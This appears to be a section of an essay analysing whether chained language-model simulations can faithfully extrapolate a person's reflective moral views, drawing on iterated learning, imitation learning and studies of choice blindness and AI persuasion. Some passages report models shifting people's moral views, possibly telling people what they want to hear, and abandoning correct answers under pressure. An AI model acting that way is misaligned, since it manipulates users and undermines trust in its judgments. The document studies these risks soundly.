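When decay is exponential, each unit of distance removes the same fraction of the remaining fidelity, so how a designer divides the distance doesn't affect the total loss. On the faster curve, short steps lose little. Each of the nine steps keeps 89% of the fidelity, while a single leap loses almost all of it. On the slower curve, fidelity falls most steeply at the start, so each of the nine steps keeps only 75%, and the chain repeats that loss nine times.

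The reply therefore works only if fidelity decays faster than exponentially. A researcher could check this with two measurements. If retention is 0.8 at some distance, taking two steps of that size helps when retention at twice the distance is below 0.64, and hurts when it is above. The studies that compare near and far questions don't measure distance, so we can't tell from them which is the case.

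Even on the faster curve, the last column is unrealistic. It implies that a designer could keep nearly all of Ana's deviation at any distance by making the steps small enough. In practice, each step probably has some loss that doesn't depend on its size, because the model has to put a view into words and then interpret those words at the next step. If this fixed loss is 5% per step, the best chain on the faster curve has thirteen steps and keeps 26% of the deviation, while a hundred steps keep 0.5%. Keeping half would require a fixed loss below about 1.3% per step.

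Whatever the curve, a long chain needs very high retention at every step.

| Number of steps | Retention needed per step to keep half of the deviation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.993 |

A simulated view can change even in a step that contains no argument. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang and colleagues asked their simulated citizens the same two-sided policy questions twice, with no debate in between. GPT-6-sol's citizens changed 16% of their answers, and the rate ranged from 5% to 30% across models. If a chain flipped a two-sided view at random 16% of the time at each step, the correlation between the starting view and the current one would be 0.68 after one step and 0.02 after ten. With a 5% flip rate, it would be 0.35 after ten steps. Keeping it at 0.5 after ten steps would require a flip rate of about 3%. These estimates are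 probably too pessimistic, since the citizens who changed their answers may have been the ones closest to undecided, and firmer views might survive many steps.

Small steps also can't produce a more accurate prediction than the best possible one-leap prediction from the same data, because all of a chain's information about Ana comes from her interview and survey. They can only recover information that a model fails to use when it predicts in one leap. There may be a fair amount to recover, since Ahn and colleagues' regression got more out of people's survey records than the language models did, though the regression could also learn from other people's answers.

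### What a chain of learners converges to

Linguists have studied a similar chain, called *iterated learning*, in which each generation learns its language from people who learned it the same way. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where this process leads if the learners are Bayesian, meaning that they use the rules of probability to combine a prior with the evidence.

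The first learner hears some sentences and works out how probable each possible language is, then picks a language at random according to those probabilities and produces new sentences in it. The next learner hears only these new sentences and does the same. If all the learners share a prior, the probability that a learner speaks a given language approaches its prior probability as the chain gets longer, whatever the first learner heard.

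Griffiths and Kalish explain that the original sentences are a single piece of information, while the prior affects every step. The prior is also the only distribution that a step leaves unchanged. Giving each learner more sentences slows the approach to the prior but doesn't prevent it. The remaining distance to the prior shrinks by roughly the same fraction with each learner.

In one of their examples, there are two languages, and learners initially give the first a 60% chance. The languages agree on half of all objects, and speakers make mistakes 5% of the time. By their formula, after five more learners, the chance that a learner speaks the first language is within one percentage point of 60%, whichever language the chain started with.

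If beliefs and noise follow normal distributions, the theorem gives the multiplication rule used above for the average result, but individual runs vary around that average because every step draws a view at random. Suppose retention is 0.8 per step, the default is 70, and the model's prior has a spread of 20. Ana starts at 30 and her neighbor at 90. After ten steps, Ana's chain ends at 66 on average and her neighbor's at 72. Each run varies around its average with a spread of about 20, so in a single pair of runs there is a 41% chance that Ana ends up above her neighbor.

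A chain like this would still appear to track the person, because its endpoints would vary as much as the model predicts people do, rather than bunching around 70. Comparing one run for Ana with one for her neighbor would not expose the problem. A researcher would have to run Ana's chain several times and notice that her endpoints differ from one another about as much as from her neighbor's.

When learners instead always choose the most probable language, they can greatly exaggerate a weak preference. In the example with two languages, learners speak the first language about 95% of the time whether its prior is 60% or 51%. To avoid random variation, a designer might have the model give its single most likely answer at each step. If the model leaned only slightly toward the view that insects matter, almost everyone's chain could then end at that view.

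People show the same pattern. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) had each participant learn a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. Over successive participants, the answers converged on the relationships that people find easiest to learn. So human traditions can also lose the information they started with, but a person reflecting alone can draw on memory and doesn't have to start again from a summary.

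Stepwise extrapolation meets the theorem's main conditions if the same model performs every step and sees only the latest view. Unlike in the theorem, each step also introduces a new fact or argument. These can lead the chain somewhere other than the model's starting prior, which is the purpose of reflection. But an article about insect brains contains no information about Ana, so it can change the view that all the chains move toward without preserving any difference between her chain and her neighbor's.

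### Whether language models behave this way

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used the theorem to measure GPT-4's prior over how long men live. They told the model a man's current age and asked how old he would be when he died. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again. They ran 100 such chains for 12 rounds each and took the final answers as an estimate of the prior.

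They did the same for other quantities, including the length of poems, the baking times of cakes and the strength of causes. The chains settled after 1 to 11 rounds, and their final distributions resembled those earlier researchers obtained from people. For causal judgments, the distributions also predicted GPT-4's answers to further questions better than two standard alternatives in three of four comparisons. Zhu and Griffiths then used the method to elicit the model's expectations about unprecedented events, such as the founding of a Mars colony.

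The method works because the chain loses information about its starting point, but a simulation of Ana must keep that information. Each round in these experiments passed on only a number or two, whereas a step in her reflection could pass on pages of reasoning, which should slow the loss. If each step retained 99% of her deviation, it would take 69 steps to lose half of it, instead of a handful.

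Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, question the interpretation of the chains from one of these tasks. In it, a model sees ten coin flips and predicts the number of heads in the next hundred. A computer then simulates ten new flips from that prediction, and the model sees those next. Zhu and Griffiths found that GPT-4's chains drifted toward coins that always land heads or always land tails, and took this to reflect its prior. Cui and Yu point out that a model with no prior would do the same. If it sees seven heads in ten and predicts seventy in a hundred, the next ten flips might happen to give eight heads, and later rounds nine and then ten. After ten heads it predicts a hundred, so every simulated flip from then on lands heads.

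Cui and Yu propose a test in which the chains start in different places. A learner that fits the theorem ends at the same distribution wherever it starts. GPT-4o-mini failed on the coin task, where its endpoints depended on the starting flips almost exactly as they would if it copied the proportion it saw. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B passed. On life expectancy, all the models ended at similar distributions regardless of the starting age. These models are old, and Cui and Yu tried only two tasks, but the theorem evidently describes some chains of language models and not others.

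A chain can be unfaithful even if it doesn't drift to the model's prior. Suppose GPT-4o-mini's behavior on coins carried over to moral views, and Ana's view started at 70 out of 100. About 70% of her chains would end at 100 and 30% at 0. The average would still be 70, so retention would be perfect, but every run would end at an extreme she never held, with a typical error of 46 points. Tests of chains should therefore measure how widely the runs scatter as well as retention.

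Other chains settle into patterns particular to the model. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence fifty times, seeing only the previous version each time. When the models always chose the most likely next word, they usually ended up repeating one sentence or a short cycle of sentences. Given "We begin with a prologue," Qwen alternated between "start" and "begin", while Llama alternated between saying that a story commences with a prologue and that a narrative begins with one. With random sampling, the sentences kept changing for longer, and some starting sentences were still yielding new versions after fifty rounds.

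Geng and colleagues also note that, mathematically, when two chains go through the same steps, no step can make their starting points easier to tell apart from the results. Differences between Ana and her neighbor can survive or shrink, but later steps can't restore a difference that an earlier step has lost. The chains can still end in different places, because there may be several states that a chain can enter but never leave.

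Retraining a model on its own output creates a slower chain of the same type. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) generated 50,000 passages with a language model, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeated this for ten generations. They scored how consistently similar meanings took similar grammatical forms. The score fell from 0.52 to 0.33 in chains that began with artificial, perfectly regular text, and ended at 0.31 in chains that began with ordinary text. The decline stopped when they kept only the passages that did best on reading tasks, as scored by a separate model, but not when they discarded passages at random. Guo and colleagues add that earlier researchers found similar dynamics in learners that are not Bayesian, since any learner that learns and reproduces imperfectly will pass on its own biases. The general worry may therefore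 still apply even if the theorem's exact conclusion does not.

### When intermediate steps do help

Machine learning also has a well-developed argument for small steps. Researchers in *gradual domain adaptation* study models that must cope with slowly changing data. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) trained a model to tell male from female high school students in American yearbook photos from 1905 to 1935. It was 98% accurate on other photos from those years but 75% accurate on photos from 1969 to 1973, by which time hairstyles, clothes and photography had changed.

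They tried to close this gap without giving the model any further correct answers. In *self-training*, a model labels new photos and then learns from those labels. Self-training directly on the later photos raised accuracy only to 77%. When the model instead worked forward through the intervening decades, labeling and learning from one batch at a time, it reached 84%. On handwritten digits that gradually rotated by up to 60 degrees, working in steps raised accuracy from 33% to 88%.

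This works because a small change leaves most of the model's labels correct, so it learns a slightly updated rule from mostly good examples. After a large change, most of its labels may be wrong, and training on them reinforces the errors. In Kumar and colleagues' theory, a model that doesn't adapt between two small shifts can go from perfect accuracy to zero.

Adapting at each stage limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it. Kumar and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error that grows exponentially with the number of steps, and constructed a case in which the loss really does grow that way. An initial loss of 1% can reach 50% within fourteen steps. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, found a much lower limit under more general assumptions. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, it is

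initial error + *L* + *n*/√*k* + 1/√(*nk*)

where *L* is the total length of the path from the first data to the last, *n* is the number of steps, and *k* is the number of new examples at each step. Here the error grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially.

In the analysis by Kumar and colleagues, each step can multiply the existing error, but a model that starts with no error and has unlimited data can stay perfect if some simple rule always separates the groups. In the analysis by Wang, Li and Zhao, each step adds error, and the limit on error grows with the path's length even if the model starts out perfect. Their formula also implies a best number of steps. They confirmed this on four datasets, where error first fell and then rose as they added steps.

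For a path of fixed length, only the last term in the formula shrinks with more steps, because each step adds *k* more real examples. If a step adds no new data, that benefit disappears and the accumulated error remains. The yearbook model could use real photographs from 1950, but a chain that simulates Ana's reflection adds no new data, because nobody can supply the views of an Ana who is halfway through her reflection.

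Artificial intermediate data may not be a good substitute for real intermediate data. Kumar and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with intermediate batches that mixed unrotated and fully rotated digits in gradually changing proportions. Each batch differed only slightly from the last, but no digit was partly rotated. Accuracy was 33.5%, about the same as with no intermediate steps. A designer who built a half-reflective Ana by blending her present view with the model's representation of a wise person might make the same mistake. Wang, Li and Zhao leave open how best to construct intermediate data when real examples are missing, and they still assume that some real data from the destination is available.

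Real data from other people could still help with the early steps. The yearbook photos from each decade show different students, so the method doesn't depend on following one person. Developers could collect the views of people who have deliberated for a day, a weekend or a year, and adapt a model to each group in turn. This would teach the model how reflection usually changes people, up to the longest time anyone has deliberated. It would improve the default at each stage more than it would improve the simulation of Ana, and the data would run out long before ideal reflection.

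### Keeping the person in the chain

If a chain loses information about Ana because her interview is included only once, the interview could instead be included at every step. The model would then use her own words each time it revised her latest view, so its prior could no longer gradually replace what is distinctive about her. But the interview describes Ana as she is now, so repeating it could also hold back changes that reflection is supposed to produce.

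A small extension of the formal model shows the trade-off. Suppose Ana's present view is 10, and ten arguments would each raise it by 2 points, so her true endpoint is 30. The default is 70, and each step keeps 93.3% of the simulated deviation from it. After each step, the original data pull the result back toward her present view with a weight *a*, so that the new view is

(1 − *a*) × (the view after the step) + *a* × (her present view)

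| Weight on the original data (*a*) | Share of her present deviation kept | Share of the change from reflection kept | Simulated endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 54 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 43% | 37 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 28% | 28 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 9% | 16 |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 10 |

A stronger anchor keeps the simulation closer to the present Ana, but it also suppresses more of the change that reflection would cause. A weight of 0.2 gives 28 when the truth is 30, but only because the pull toward the default happens to make up for the change that the anchor suppressed. Suppose two other people also start at 10, and reflection would leave one at 10 and take the other to 50. The same chain puts them at 22 and 33, so their simulated endpoints are 11 points apart, while their true endpoints are 40 points apart.

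An anchored chain would also pass the tests that detect a simulation dominated by its default. Ana's endpoint would differ from her neighbor's because their present views differ. If a researcher fine-tuned the model to shift its default by ten points, her endpoint would move by only two, which suggests retention of 0.8. Neither test would show that the simulation had left out most of the reflection. To detect that, a researcher would have to vary the arguments and check whether the endpoint changes about as much as real people's views do.

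Language models seem prone to freezing on their starting views. Jang and colleagues found that a one-line reminder of their starting side kept simulated citizens from changing their minds, and traced the effect to the citizens' own earlier remarks. The citizens began changing their minds again when the researchers removed these remarks from the prompt, but not when they removed the remarks of another citizen on the same side. Every step of a chain begins with the simulated person's own previous view, so a chain might freeze even without the interview, depending on how the prompt presents that view.

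A simulation whose agents never change their minds can look accurate in a test. When Jang and colleagues told each Shin-Kori agent what the real respondent had answered in the first survey, the simulated panels ended closer to the real one, but mostly because the agents took the side they were given. The real panel's balance of opinion shifted by only about two points, so agents that never changed their minds would have predicted the final balance well. A deliberation that changed many people's minds in one direction would be a better test of an anchored chain.

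A designer could try to anchor only the parts of Ana that reflection should leave alone. The prompt might repeat how she weighs evidence, whom she trusts and what she has lived through, but leave out her current opinion of insects. This seems better than repeating the whole interview, but the parts to anchor are hard to separate from the opinions to examine. Repeating Ana's conviction that people come first in every prompt may settle the question about insects in advance, but if the prompts leave it out, the chain may lose what most distinguishes her from the default. Ana is better placed than a designer to decide whether that conviction is part of who she is or one more opinion for reflection to examine, and a chain that runs without her does not let her decide.

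## Returning to the real person at checkpoints

Ana could make that decision herself if the simulation paused every few steps to consult her. She would read the view it had reached, along with the facts and arguments that led there, and say whether she now held it. If she didn't, she would correct it, and the next steps would start from her version. Of the four replies, only these checkpoints add new information about Ana after the start, so only they can restore differences between her and her neighbor that a chain has lost.

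How much fidelity the checkpoints restore depends on whether the real person can recognize that a view isn't hers before reading it changes her mind.

### Why correction slows the growth of errors

This reply draws on imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task by copying an expert. For example, developers might record someone driving and train a program to predict the steering from the camera image. The recordings show only the situations a good driver gets into. Once the program drifts toward the edge of the road, it receives images unlike any in its training data and is likely to make further mistakes.

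Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a program makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert would encounter, and one mistake can lead it to keep making mistakes for the rest of the task. Over *T* steps, the expected number of mistakes can then be as high as *T*²ε, because a longer task has both more chances for a first mistake and more steps left to go wrong afterward.

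*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the example of a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. By the paper's formula, a program with a 1% error rate that relies on its own previous predictions makes an average of 1.9 mistakes over 20 items and 6.4 over 40. If someone gave it the correct previous item each time, it would average only 0.2 mistakes over 20 items and 0.4 over 40.

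Their method, DAgger, lets the program drive while the expert says what the right move would have been in each situation it reaches. The developers add these answers to the training data, retrain the program and repeat, so the program learns what to do after its own mistakes. If it still makes mistakes with probability ε in the situations it reaches, the total extra loss is at most *uT*ε, where *u* is the most loss that one wrong move can add if the expert takes over immediately afterward. When *u* stays small, doubling the length of the task only doubles this limit.

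When mistakes are hard to undo, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the advantage disappears. For Ana, *u* is small if she can look at a view that went wrong several steps ago and work out what she would have thought instead, but large if the mistaken view has convinced her.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that correction is not always necessary. A program can avoid quadratic growth by learning from recordings alone if it uses a suitable training objective and one rule for every step, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. When the expert's behavior varies, quadratic growth can return. The proof also assumes that developers have recordings of the expert doing the whole task, which don't exist for ideal reflection.

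*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially, not just quadratically, in simple tasks where actions vary continuously, such as steering. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), changing the learning procedure can't prevent this. Ana's view on a 100-point scale also varies continuously, but these results are worst cases from control problems, and we can't tell how closely moral reflection resembles them. The theory gives a good reason to consult her along the way, but it doesn't establish how much that would help.

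### How much retention checkpoints can maintain

The formal model gives a more specific answer. Suppose each step keeps a fraction *r* of Ana's deviation from the default, checkpoints come every *k* steps, and each correction restores a share *c* of what the simulation has lost. If retention is *R* just after one checkpoint, it is *Rr*ᵏ just before the next, and the correction then adds back *c*(1 − *Rr*ᵏ). Over many checkpoints, *R* settles at

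*c* / (1 − (1 − *c*)*r*ᵏ)

The table uses *r* = 0.9 and *k* = 5. In the last column, the default is 70 and Ana's true view is 30.

| Share restored (*c*) | Retention just after a checkpoint | Retention just before the next | Ana's simulated view just after a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 42 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 61 |

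Without checkpoints, the same chain would keep about 0.5% of her deviation after 50 steps and almost none after 100. With checkpoints, retention levels off, and a chain of 1,000 steps keeps as much as one of 50. This large improvement lasts as long as *c* stays constant.

More frequent checkpoints can make up for weak corrections. When *c* is 0.1, consulting Ana after every step raises the long-run level from 0.21 to 0.53. When checkpoints are very far apart, almost nothing is retained from one to the next, so retention just after each one is about *c*.

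A short trial would make weak checkpoints look better than they are. With *c* at 0.1, retention is 0.63 after the first checkpoint, 0.33 after the third and 0.25 after the fifth. Developers who stopped after the first checkpoint would report three times the fidelity the method can sustain.

The formula measures loss against the view Ana would hold if she had considered the same facts and arguments as the simulation. If she hasn't considered them, she can only compare the simulated view with her present one. Her corrections would then keep the simulation near her starting point, just as repeating her interview at every step would.

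### Whether people notice views that are not theirs

*c* is likely to fall as the simulation gets further from what Ana can follow. Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer could not have checked a proposal for the code of a friendly AI. If Ana doesn't understand a view, she might reject it because it is strange or accept it because it seems clever, and neither response would restore the fidelity the simulation had lost.

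People can also fail to notice changes to views they understand well. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people walking through a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. When the participants turned back to the first page to explain their answers, a hidden slip of paper had come off, reversing the meaning of two statements but leaving the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that they should be allowed to do it.

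Participants noticed only 41% of these reversals at the time, and 69% of participants accepted at least one of the two. This is called *choice blindness*. More than half (53%) argued unequivocally for the opposite of a view they had just expressed. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals than others. Participants were more likely to notice when their rating was extreme, but they still missed 31% of reversals at the endpoints of the scale.

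If Ana fully corrected the errors she noticed and accepted the rest, *c* would equal her detection rate. At 41%, with *r* and *k* unchanged, retention would settle at 0.63.

This estimate could be too low, because Ana would know that the view might be wrong and could take her time over it, whereas Hall and colleagues' participants had no reason to suspect a trick. But the participants had given their answers minutes earlier, and Ana would have no earlier answer to compare with. The reversals they missed were also large, moving their ratings by 4.4 points on average, or more than half the scale. With *c* at 0.5, Ana's simulated view would drift by only about 12 points out of 100 between checkpoints, which should be easier to miss.

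Hall and colleagues resist the conclusion that people who miss a reversal had no real opinion to begin with, because the statements in the study covered prominent public controversies and a great many people would then have no real opinions about them. They suggest that people's moral attitudes may be more flexible than surveys imply. If so, Ana might sincerely defend either side of a question depending on which one she found under her name, and there might be no fixed view for her corrections to restore.

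Detection can be much worse when the material is unfamiliar. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses, then sometimes showed them the one they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed 9% of the swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected response, which called Lucifer a planet. If *c* were 0.09, retention would settle at 0.19. Ana surely cares more about her moral views than these people cared about chatbot responses, but several pages of simulated reasoning on a question she has never considered might be just as unfamiliar.

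At these rates, Ana's approval is also weak evidence that a simulated view is hers. Suppose the view is equally likely to be Ana's or the opposite, and she always accepts her own view. If she accepts the opposite view 59% of the time, as the participants in the park did at first, her acceptance raises the probability that the view is hers from 50% to 63%. If she accepts the opposite view 91% of the time, as in Wu's experiment, the probability rises only to 52%.

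Another AI could check the simulation to save Ana time, but it would have no information about her that the simulation lacked, and it might be easy to mislead. Wu also told 15 language models that they had preferred a response they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, but some models depended on being able to read their earlier reasoning. Without it, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the error 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. When Wu described the models' choices correctly but pressed them to change, the median model did so 91% of the time.

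Developers who trained a simulation on Ana's corrections might not notice if many of the corrections were wrong. Wu randomly reversed some of the human preferences used to train two small reward models, which score responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved once 16% of the preferences were wrong for one model and 33% for the other. The usual accuracy measure changed much less, so a developer checking only accuracy might have missed the problem.

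### When the person moves toward the simulation

Ana might also approve a simulated view because reading it persuaded her. She would then correct little, and the simulation would appear faithful even though her view had shifted toward it.

Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, tested something close to a checkpoint. They asked 192 people aged 18 to 28 to describe a decision they were facing, such as whether to become a doctor or an engineer. Some then talked for several minutes with an AI version of themselves 30 years older. It had an aged face and a copy of their voice, and it described having taken one of the options. Among those who met a future self for each option, 34% changed their preference, compared with 11% of those who thought about the decision alone.

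Another group also met a future self who had taken a third option that the system invented, such as becoming a professor of bioengineering. Of these 40 people, eight chose the new option, while one of the 37 in the control group chose something other than their original two options. Nobody had suggested a third option to the control group, so simply hearing a new idea may explain much of the difference. Still, people changed their plans after talking to simulations that nobody had tested for accuracy. Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed every future self to describe a life that turned out well, and they warn users not to treat the conversations as prophecies.

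An AI can also shift people's moral views in a lasting way. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) made two versions of GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules, such as a rule against harming people, and the other from whatever produced the best overall outcome. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the versions a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

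Each version of the discussions strengthened the kind of reasoning it used. Right after the discussions, the size of the difference implied about a 74% chance that a random person from the rules group would rely more on rules than a random person from the outcomes group. Two weeks later the chance was still about 65%, where 50% would mean no difference. The dilemmas were the same each time, so some participants may simply have remembered the arguments.

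A second experiment, with 274 people, suggests that the effect can spread to other topics. Participants who discussed the dilemmas with the rules version relied more on rules. Lyu and colleagues linked this change to lower support for ten of eleven new policies, including mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia. The change that the outcomes version produced had no clear effect on views about the policies.

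Lyu and colleagues gave their models a moral theory to argue from, so an ordinary assistant would probably have a weaker influence. But a simulation with low retention would still tend to argue toward its default. Suppose each checkpoint moves the real Ana 5% of the way to that default, and she then corrects the simulation perfectly. The simulation would match her after every checkpoint, so *c* and measured retention would both be 1. But after 14 checkpoints, she would have lost about half of the deviation from the default that she would otherwise have kept. Comparing the simulation with Ana could not reveal this loss, because both would have moved together.

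Evidence also suggests that an AI's influence can resemble ordinary reflection. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six language models. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals that earlier deliberative polls had covered, and the rest discussed travel. Across 65 proposals, the average shifts in opinion after the policy conversations correlated with the shifts in the polls, while the shifts after the travel conversations did not.

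This supports the reply up to a point. If a conversation with an AI tends to move people in the direction that study and discussion would, then some of its influence on Ana may be part of the reflection she was meant to do, and a change of mind at a checkpoint would not always be a loss. But the correlation concerns group averages, so it can't show that each person moved as they would have in a poll. The researchers also caution that a model may move people in the same direction by different means.

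However, the standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10 after the AI conversations, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans also shrank in the polls but not in the conversations. This rise in standard deviation was not significantly larger than in the travel group (*p* = 0.07), so it may have little to do with the policy discussions.

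Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx suggest that the models may have given people the answers they wanted to hear, although they did not test this. A simulation that did this at checkpoints would confirm Ana's present opinions instead of pulling her toward its default. She would probably approve of the simulation either way. Consulting several models might not help, because the six in the study influenced people in very similar ways.

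### Correcting simulations with a sample of people

A designer interested in a whole population can also use real people to correct the simulated average. Suppose 10,000 simulated people average 67 on the scale about insects. The designer asks 100 real people the same question, and they average 55, while simulations of those same 100 people average 66. Those simulations are 11 points too high on average, so the designer subtracts 11 from 67 and estimates 56 for the population.

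Hullman, Broska and colleagues call this approach *statistical calibration* in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026). It can remove systematic error even when the simulations are poor, as long as the real people are a fair sample of the population and the model was not trained on their answers. Researchers can also choose how much weight to give the simulations, and lower it toward zero if the simulations prove uninformative. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026), van Loon and Kanopka extend the approach to randomized experiments, where simulated answers supplement real ones.

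Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tried this on three survey questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Simulations alone missed the real average by 35–86%, depending on how the researchers produced them. With 100 real answers to each question and a well-chosen weight, the error fell to 3–5%.

Most of that accuracy came from the real people. In the best case, adding the simulations made the 100 answers as informative as 114. When the researchers gave the simulations full weight, the results were less precise than those from the 100 answers alone. Hullman and colleagues report a similarly small gain from a project that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were as informative as 11,275 human decisions at most.

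Every version of this method needs real answers to the question the designer wants to settle. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) shows how to use earlier surveys to predict how many people each new question will need, but researchers still have to ask those people, so the method cannot be used for the reflective endpoint.

Answers from people who had spent a weekend studying insects could still correct the simulated average for that early stage. They would not correct the simulation of Ana, because, as Krsteski and colleagues point out, the guarantee covers only the corrected average, not the individual answers that go into it.

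Hullman and colleagues also ask whether researchers who have collected enough human answers to correct a simulation might be just as happy using those answers alone. The same question applies to Ana. If she has thought about insects carefully enough to correct a simulation of what she would think, she already has the answer the simulation was meant to provide.

### How far checkpoints can reach

Retention just after a checkpoint stays above 1/2 in the long run only if the chain loses less than *c*/(1 − *c*) of the simulated deviation between checkpoints. The table shows how many steps this allows.

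| Share restored (*c*) | Most the chain can lose between checkpoints | Steps allowed if each keeps 95% | If each keeps 90% | If each keeps 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Everything | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| 0.4 | 67% | 21 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 33% | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 2 | 1 | None |

If the simulation makes a single leap between checkpoints instead of several steps, a *c* of 0.25 allows a leap of 0.5 to 0.8 times the distance at which *s* is 1/2, depending on the decay curve. Retention is lower before each correction than after it, so if a designer wants retention to stay above 1/2 throughout, the chain can never lose half or more between checkpoints, however good Ana's corrections are.

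This reply tolerates rapid decay better than the others, as long as Ana can restore at least half of what the simulation loses. But *c* is likely to fall as the simulated view moves beyond what she can judge, and the amount of loss the reply can tolerate falls with it. Once *c* reaches zero, any decay means that the default will eventually determine the result.

To keep *c* high, Ana has to work through the arguments herself before each checkpoint. The simulation can then run only slightly ahead of her and must stop when she does. She might manage a few decades of occasional reflection, far less than centuries of reflection with full information. Leike accepted much the same limit in 2023 by proposing to wait for real people to change their minds.

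This leaves a form of assisted reflection, in which the simulation makes suggestions and Ana decides. It could point out that two of her beliefs conflict, or predict which argument would trouble her most and show it to her. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) recommends a similar division of labor for AI versions of people that hold first conversations with potential dates or cofounders. These conversations helped predict whom the real people would like, but the AI versions could not judge the other person as their owners would, and making them sound more like their owners made them less accurate. The paper therefore advises people to treat the AI versions' recommendations as hints and confirm them by meeting.

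Low retention does less harm when the simulation only makes suggestions, because Ana loses little more than the time it takes to reject a bad one. The simulation would still influence which arguments she read and in what order, so she would have reason to consult other people and read books it hadn't suggested. She would also be doing most of the reflecting herself, so a designer who needs to know her reflective endpoint in advance can't get it from checkpoints.
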